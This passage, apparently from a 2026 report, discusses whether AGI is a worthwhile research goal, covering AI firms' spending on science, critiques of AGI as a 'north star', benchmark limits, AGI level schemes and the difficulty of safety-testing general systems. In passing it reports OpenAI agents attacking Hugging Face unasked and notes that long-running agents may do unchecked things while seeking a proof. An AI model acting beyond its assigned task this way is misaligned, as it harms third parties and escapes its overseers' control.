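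- Isomorphic Labs raised $600 million in March 2025. Alphabet invested about $91 billion that year, mostly in servers and data centres.
- Anthropic spent more than $3 billion on marketing in the first half of 2026, according to Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom*. A comparable figure for its work on disease would be informative.

Even the totals for computing are hard to use. Garfinkle puts Anthropic's spending on computing for model research alone at about $9.7 billion in those six months, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives a smaller figure for all of the company's computing, so at least one of the figures must measure something else.

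A low share of spending on science is also weaker evidence than it seems. Someone who believes the leverage argument and someone who uses the promise only to sell software would both spend nearly everything on the solver first. Scientific work can also be cheap, as OpenAI's October results in mathematics were. Only changes in spending over time can distinguish the two motives, because a believer should move money towards science as the solver becomes able to do it. Both OpenAI and Anthropic now report discoveries, so that shift should be starting.

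Companies' motives are clearer from what they do when the promise costs them money. DeepMind gave away 200 million protein structures that drug companies would have paid for, which is hard to explain as marketing alone. When it published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, it withheld the code and reserved commercial use for Isomorphic Labs. After scientists protested, DeepMind released the code that November, but only for non-commercial research. Google DeepMind seems to have both motives, and the commercial one has grown stronger as the technology has become more valuable.

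American law shields most public companies from lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, as long as they include proper warnings, but this protection doesn't cover an initial public offering. Exaggeration in a prospectus can therefore be expensive. Anthropic kept its ambitious claims in its prospectus but wrote that AI was "potentially" going to cure diseases and that its molecular machine "might" become a tool. The company evidently believes the promise enough to repeat it despite the legal risk, but not enough to drop the qualifications.

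A company that wanted to settle the question could publicly commit in advance, for example, to devoting a tenth of its computing power to diseases that its customers won't pay to cure once its models reached a stated level in biology. An outside auditor could check that it did. Investors might object, because a tenth of the computing power behind $16.8 billion of quarterly revenue is worth a great deal. Anthropic has already warned them in its prospectus that pursuing AI's wider benefits is "to some degree in tension with the natural incentives of a for-profit ...".

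## Whether AGI is a good goal for a research field

A company may choose AGI as its goal because investors will fund it. Researchers elsewhere need a better reason, and a clear definition of AGI wouldn't be enough to justify the goal. Building the world's tallest tower is a clear goal, but architecture would suffer if every architect pursued it.

The fullest case against AGI as a shared goal comes from Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They don't define AGI, because disagreement about its meaning is one of their main themes. They describe six "traps" that stop researchers from choosing worthwhile goals, and argue that the present enthusiasm for AGI makes each one worse, though all six existed before it.

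People fall into the *illusion of consensus* when they use the same word and assume they want the same thing. OpenAI and Hassabis, for example, both want AGI but define it differently. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think disagreement about a word's meaning does harm when nobody notices it, but they don't object to contested words as such. People also disagree about what privacy means, and that disagreement helps the idea adapt to new technology.

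Vague goals also make weak research harder to detect, which the paper calls *supercharging bad science*. In one of its examples, researchers treated a model's ability to link objects in a picture to their wider context as evidence of "imagination". Researchers also often try many things, then report the one that worked as if they had planned it. If a team tests twenty useless changes to a model, and each has a 5 per cent chance of looking like an improvement by luck, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will. Other researchers can catch the mistake if the team made a specific claim, but they have little to check if it claimed only to have taken a step towards AGI.

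*Presuming value-neutrality* means presenting a choice about values as purely technical. The paper's example is Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence. The criticism is fair, since somebody has to choose the formula's weights.

In a *goal lottery*, a field adopts a goal because of luck or incentives, regardless of its merits. While industry invested in expert systems, researchers neglected deep learning for decades. It revived in the 2010s partly because widely available chips happened to suit it. This history is a good argument for supporting several approaches at once, and a reason to distrust any consensus about which goals are realistic, including a consensus against AGI.

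*Normalized exclusion* means leaving people out when choosing the goals, such as the communities that will live with the technology, researchers who can't afford enough computing power, or experts in other subjects. For example, when journalists repeat a claim that AI can replace the experts in some field, they often don't ask any of those experts. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without referring to research on human intelligence tests.

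### Generality debt

Programmers use "technical debt" to describe shortcuts that save work now but create more later. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call their remaining trap *generality debt*, which builds up when people rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for.

One postponed decision is what "general" means. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight senses of the word in machine learning, which the examples below illustrate.

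| What "general" can mean | Example |
|---|---|
| Performs many different tasks | Gato, which DeepMind trained on 604 tasks |
| Can learn any task, as opposed to a fixed list | AlphaZero's learning method, which worked for chess, Go and shogi |
| Works on data it did not see in training | AlphaFold, predicting structures that nobody had published |
| Handles many kinds of data | A model that accepts text, pictures and sound |
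| Does things that surprise people | A chatbot that does well on medical exam questions without special medical training |
| Serves many goals | A route planner that can find the fastest, cheapest or prettiest route |
| Accepts problems in a general language | ChatGPT, which takes instructions in ordinary English |
| Represents every problem internally in the same way | The General Problem Solver, with its states and operators |

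AlphaFold is general in one of these senses and narrow in most of the others. So a team that wants to make its system "more general" has to decide which kinds of generality it wants and what it would give up to get them.

People can start relying on a general-purpose system before anyone has decided what error rate is acceptable for a particular use, who will check the answers and who is responsible for mistakes. Suppose a hospital buys a general assistant that gets one answer in a hundred wrong. That may be fine for drafting letters, which a doctor reads before signing. But if staff also ask it for drug doses 2,000 times a day, it will give them about 20 wrong doses daily. A company that made a dose calculator would have had to make those decisions before nurses came to depend on it.

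Putting off the choice of a purpose isn't always a mistake, though. The companies that built the first personal computers in the 1970s didn't know that accountants would want them for spreadsheets, and they might have built worse machines if they had needed to settle on a purpose first. Postponing a decision makes sense when people will know more later and mistakes in the meantime do little harm. That was true of home computers and is often true of chatbots, but not of drug doses. Postponing a decision may also leave it to someone else. A company that sells a general model gets its money immediately and can leave hospitals, schools and courts to work out what the model is safe for.

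### Testing a system without a stated purpose

In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the related argument that undefined systems such as AGI "cannot be appropriately tested for safety", according to an abstract reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society. Engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions, such as the traffic, wind and temperatures that a bridge will have to withstand. Nobody can list such conditions for a system that its developers advertise as able to learn and act in any environment. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead, according to a summary by Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*.

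The lack of a task list is a more fundamental problem than the cost of testing. Without a list, testers can't work out how many trials they need, because they don't know what they are sampling from.

People have no stated purpose either, yet governments license them for particular jobs. Passing a driving test doesn't show that someone would be a safe surgeon. Regulators could treat a general model the same way and approve it for reading X-rays, for example, after testing it on X-rays. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) accept the need for such testing in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, where they write that tests of general ability are no substitute for testing a system on the work it will do.

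Licences work for people partly because a surgeon can be in only one operating theatre at a time. A single model may serve millions of users at once, so a fault that nobody tested for can appear everywhere on the same day. A licence also covers only the approved use, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were doing something nobody had asked them to do. Gebru and Torres are right that nobody can certify a general system as safe for every purpose, but regulators could still certify it for some.

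Gebru and Torres also trace the pursuit of AGI to twentieth-century eugenics, through seven ideologies that they group under the acronym TESCREAL. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative. The argument about testing does not depend on this history, because the ideology of a system's builders does not affect whether anyone can test the system.

### The museum of everything

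Nobody can test a system on everything, so researchers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a way of scoring them. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no benchmark can measure general ability. The title comes from a 1974 children's book in which Grover, a Muppet from *Sesame Street*, visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. He walks through the Carrot Room and the Tall Hall, then opens a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

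Their main examples are two influential benchmarks. Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of the photograph collection ImageNet, described it as an attempt to "map the entire world of objects". But 45 per cent of its pictures came from the United States and about 1 per cent each from China and India. The researchers who made GLUE, a test of general language understanding, asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals and kept eight or nine, all in English. They rejected some of the others for practical reasons such as licensing. When a Microsoft model beat the human score on a harder version of GLUE in January 2021, the company called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

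A pollster can estimate how forty million people will vote by asking a thousand of them, if she picks the thousand at random from the electoral roll. But there is no list of all possible tasks to pick from, so researchers tend to use whatever tasks are available. Adding more tasks in this way doesn't make the sample representative.

Average scores can also mislead. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who pointed out that 80 per cent accuracy may be good enough for classifying irises, but that someone about to eat a wild mushroom may want 99 per cent or more. A system that scores 99 on irises and 81 on mushrooms has the same average, 90, as a system with those scores reversed, but a mushroom picker could use only the second.

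Raji and colleagues would use benchmarks only for specific, practical tasks. To investigate broader abilities, they suggest methods such as deliberately searching for failures, checking results separately for different groups of people, and removing parts of a system to see what each contributes. They considered only claims of general ability within vision or language, not AGI itself. But if no benchmark can represent all of vision, it must be even harder to build one that represents all of thought.

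### Attempts to measure AGI

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, replaced a single threshold for AGI with a series of levels. They separate performance, meaning how well a system does a task, from generality, meaning how many kinds of task it can do that well.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
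|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and its rivals |
| Competent | At least as good as 50 per cent of skilled adults | Siri and Alexa | None |
| Expert | At least as good as 90 per cent | Grammarly, a grammar checker | None |
| Virtuoso | At least as good as 99 per cent | Deep Blue and AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

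To reach a level, a general system must perform at that level on most mental tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues thought that OpenAI's definition of AGI best matched the Virtuoso level and that many other definitions matched Competent. The levels do much to remove the illusion of consensus, because two people who disagree about whether AGI is near may discover that one means Competent and the other Virtuoso.

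Morris and colleagues left open which tasks should count and how many make up "most". They called for a "living benchmark", to which testers would keep adding tasks until the only failures left were too unusual to matter. This partly answers Raji and colleagues, because developers can't prepare a system for tasks that nobody has written yet. But someone still has to choose the new tasks, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the choice of benchmarks and any revision of the levels remain tied to the laboratory that proposed the levels, which also builds some of the systems to be rated.

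The levels also divide systems into only two categories, narrow and general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposed five grades of generality instead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that the grades depend on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered.

Another approach borrows from psychology. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the mental abilities of a well-educated adult, in both breadth and skill. The co-authors include Bengio, Schmidt and Marcus, who rarely agree about AI. The paper uses a standard theory of human intelligence to divide ability into ten areas, such as mathematics, visual processing and working memory, each worth 10 per cent of the total. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent. Both scored zero for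 storing new long-term memories. The score doesn't cover physical skills or specialised professional knowledge, and Hendrycks and colleagues say it doesn't directly predict how much work AI will automate.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objected to the equal weights. A system that was perfect in nine areas but could never remember anything new would score 90 per cent, the same as one that scored 90 per cent in every area. Multiplying the ten scores together would prevent this, because a zero in one area would make the total zero. But hearing is one of the ten areas, so a deaf professor would also score zero. Whoever combines the scores has to judge which abilities matter most, and they can't get the answer from psychology.

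Burnell and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring ten abilities separately, with no total. They would compare a system's score on each ability with those of a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school. Developers wouldn't see the tasks in advance, and an independent organisation would check the results. But there are still no good tests for much of attention, learning, social understanding and metacognition, which includes knowing the limits of one's own knowledge.

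Burnell and colleagues leave creativity out of the ten abilities, partly because they doubt that anyone can measure it objectively. But Hassabis, who ran their laboratory when they wrote the paper, considers real invention essential to AGI. Writing sixteen years after DeepMind set out to build AGI, Burnell and colleagues also say there is "no clear framework for measuring progress" towards it.

### What to aim for instead

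Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make three recommendations:

1. **Be specific.** Researchers should state their scientific, engineering and social goals precisely enough for others to judge whether the goals are worthwhile.
2. **Pursue many goals in many ways.** For example, the field could divide its computing power more evenly among different projects instead of spending most of it on AGI.
3. **Let more people choose the goals.** They should include users, experts in other fields, the workers who label data, and people whom the technology will affect.

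*Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) applauds serious research on AGI but sets the subject aside to concentrate on the effects of current and near-term systems.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also consider the reply that researchers should keep AGI as the goal and define it better. They credit Morris and colleagues with progress against two of the traps and admit they can't rule out further improvements. But they reject AGI as the goal for three reasons. A single unifying goal conflicts with having many specific ones. The term has become so famous that even careful researchers who use it may encourage hype. Finally, they think that technology should benefit people and that researchers who focus on building AGI often lose sight of this.

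The conflict with other goals is the most convincing of these reasons, but it counts only against making AGI the goal of the whole field, since a field with many goals can include AGI among them. The appeal to human benefit is weaker. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues propose "supporting and benefiting human beings" as the overarching goal if the field needs one, but this is at least as vague as AGI and can create the same illusion of consensus. OpenAI's mission is already to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could reply that researchers have established ways to check whether a technology meets people's needs. They do for a hearing aid, but this is much harder to check for a technology that may change most people's jobs.

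Loosely defined goals have organised productive research before. Raji and colleagues, who criticise ImageNet's claim to cover the entire world of objects, accept that the deep learning movement would not have been possible without it. In 1971 the US Congress passed the National Cancer Act, later known as the start of the "war on cancer", although cancer is a large family of diseases with different causes. The goal of beating cancer has not been met, but the research funding helped scientists learn how genes cause it, and the American death rate from cancer has fallen by about a third since 1991, partly because fewer people smoke.

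In both cases the grand aim attracted people and money, and researchers used narrower targets to check whether they were making progress. DeepMind did the same, testing its systems on Atari games, Go and protein structures. So Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are right that specific goals are essential, but researchers can pursue them while working toward a vague one.

### Who benefits from the goal

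Vagueness can also be useful to the people who promote AGI. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025), who also worked on the paper about Grover's museum, call the term a "vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance. Meanwhile, they argue, the term helps companies avoid accountability. They note that Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta was trying to build AGI, said he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of it. They also think promises of AGI helped motivate a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the US House of Representatives passed in May 2025 and the Senate later removed.

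The companies do have a financial motive, but a vague term can still refer to something real. Hanna and Bender's description of chatbots as programs proficient only at predicting words has aged badly, but their advice has held up better. They suggest responding to anyone who promises or threatens AGI by asking which social or political problems that person wants to paper over. One of their examples is California governor Gavin Newsom's suggestion that AI could solve homelessness. Californians already know that rents are high and that the state has too few homes, so the promise of a future solution could become an excuse for not building them.

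Medicine is a harder case for critics because nearly everyone wants the promised cures. Some doubt that AGI would deliver them. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*, the physician and scientist Emilia Javorsky argued that biology's complexity, poor data and bad incentives limit progress more than a lack of intelligence does. Demsas (2026), in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?*, wonders whether people would want to live with an AI powerful enough to find a cure.

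In *Curing cancer won't redeem AI*, Teslo (2026) argues that even if AI could cure cancer, a cure wouldn't address people's fears about AI. In an Anthropic survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, 64 per cent worried that AI would cause job losses, the most common fear in every state. Teslo thinks they fear losing more than a wage, because work also gives people status, belonging and a sense of control over their lives. She cites polls in which Americans strongly preferred new well-paid jobs to income support. She has a background in biology and regards curing disease as a noble mission, but she doesn't think a vague promise of cures is worth making most people permanently unnecessary.

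The polls fit her interpretation but don't prove it. Someone might prefer a job to a government payment only because the government can stop the payment. Her argument may also persuade healthy people more than people with cancer, who need to survive before they can enjoy any agency. But it shows a problem with OpenAI's aim of building AI that outperforms people at most paid work, which is very close to what survey respondents fear. A specialised system that cured cancer would put far fewer people out of work.

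### What the results of 2026 change

The broad gains of 2026 came mostly from companies trying to build general systems. This is weaker evidence that AGI is a good goal than it seems, because those companies also had most of the money. If they had 90 per cent of the computing power in AI research, they might produce about 90 per cent of the results even if aiming at AGI made no difference.

The Mathematical Olympiad gives better evidence, because Google DeepMind tried both a specialized system and a general model there. The general model did better, though it also came a year later. This makes it hard to argue that AGI has no merit as an engineering goal and that the field adopted it only through luck and incentives. The accusation of bad science is also weaker now in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof regardless of the hype around it.

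The objection to universal benchmarks is as strong as before. The Riemann hypothesis was a specific problem, the kind of test Raji and colleagues prefer, and solving it doesn't show that Claude can plan a city's water supply. Gebru and Torres's objection is now more urgent, because companies let thousands of agents work for days at a time. The proof checker Lean can confirm that the agents' proof is correct, but it can't show what else they did while looking for it.

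Better results also don't widen the choice of goals. OpenAI itself chose the mathematics problems it gave its model in 2026. It could have asked doctors in poor countries or plant scientists which problems they wanted solved, though many of the solutions would have been harder to check. A system that can work on almost anything makes this choice more important, because every problem its owner picks uses computing power that could have gone to another.

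An AI company could keep AGI as its own goal and still set aside some of its computing power, letting panels of outside scientists, patients and public health officials decide how to use it. Panels of astronomers already allocate time on the Hubble Space Telescope in a similar way, and they have to turn down most applicants. Most of OpenAI's October results needed little computing, so even a small share could cover many problems.
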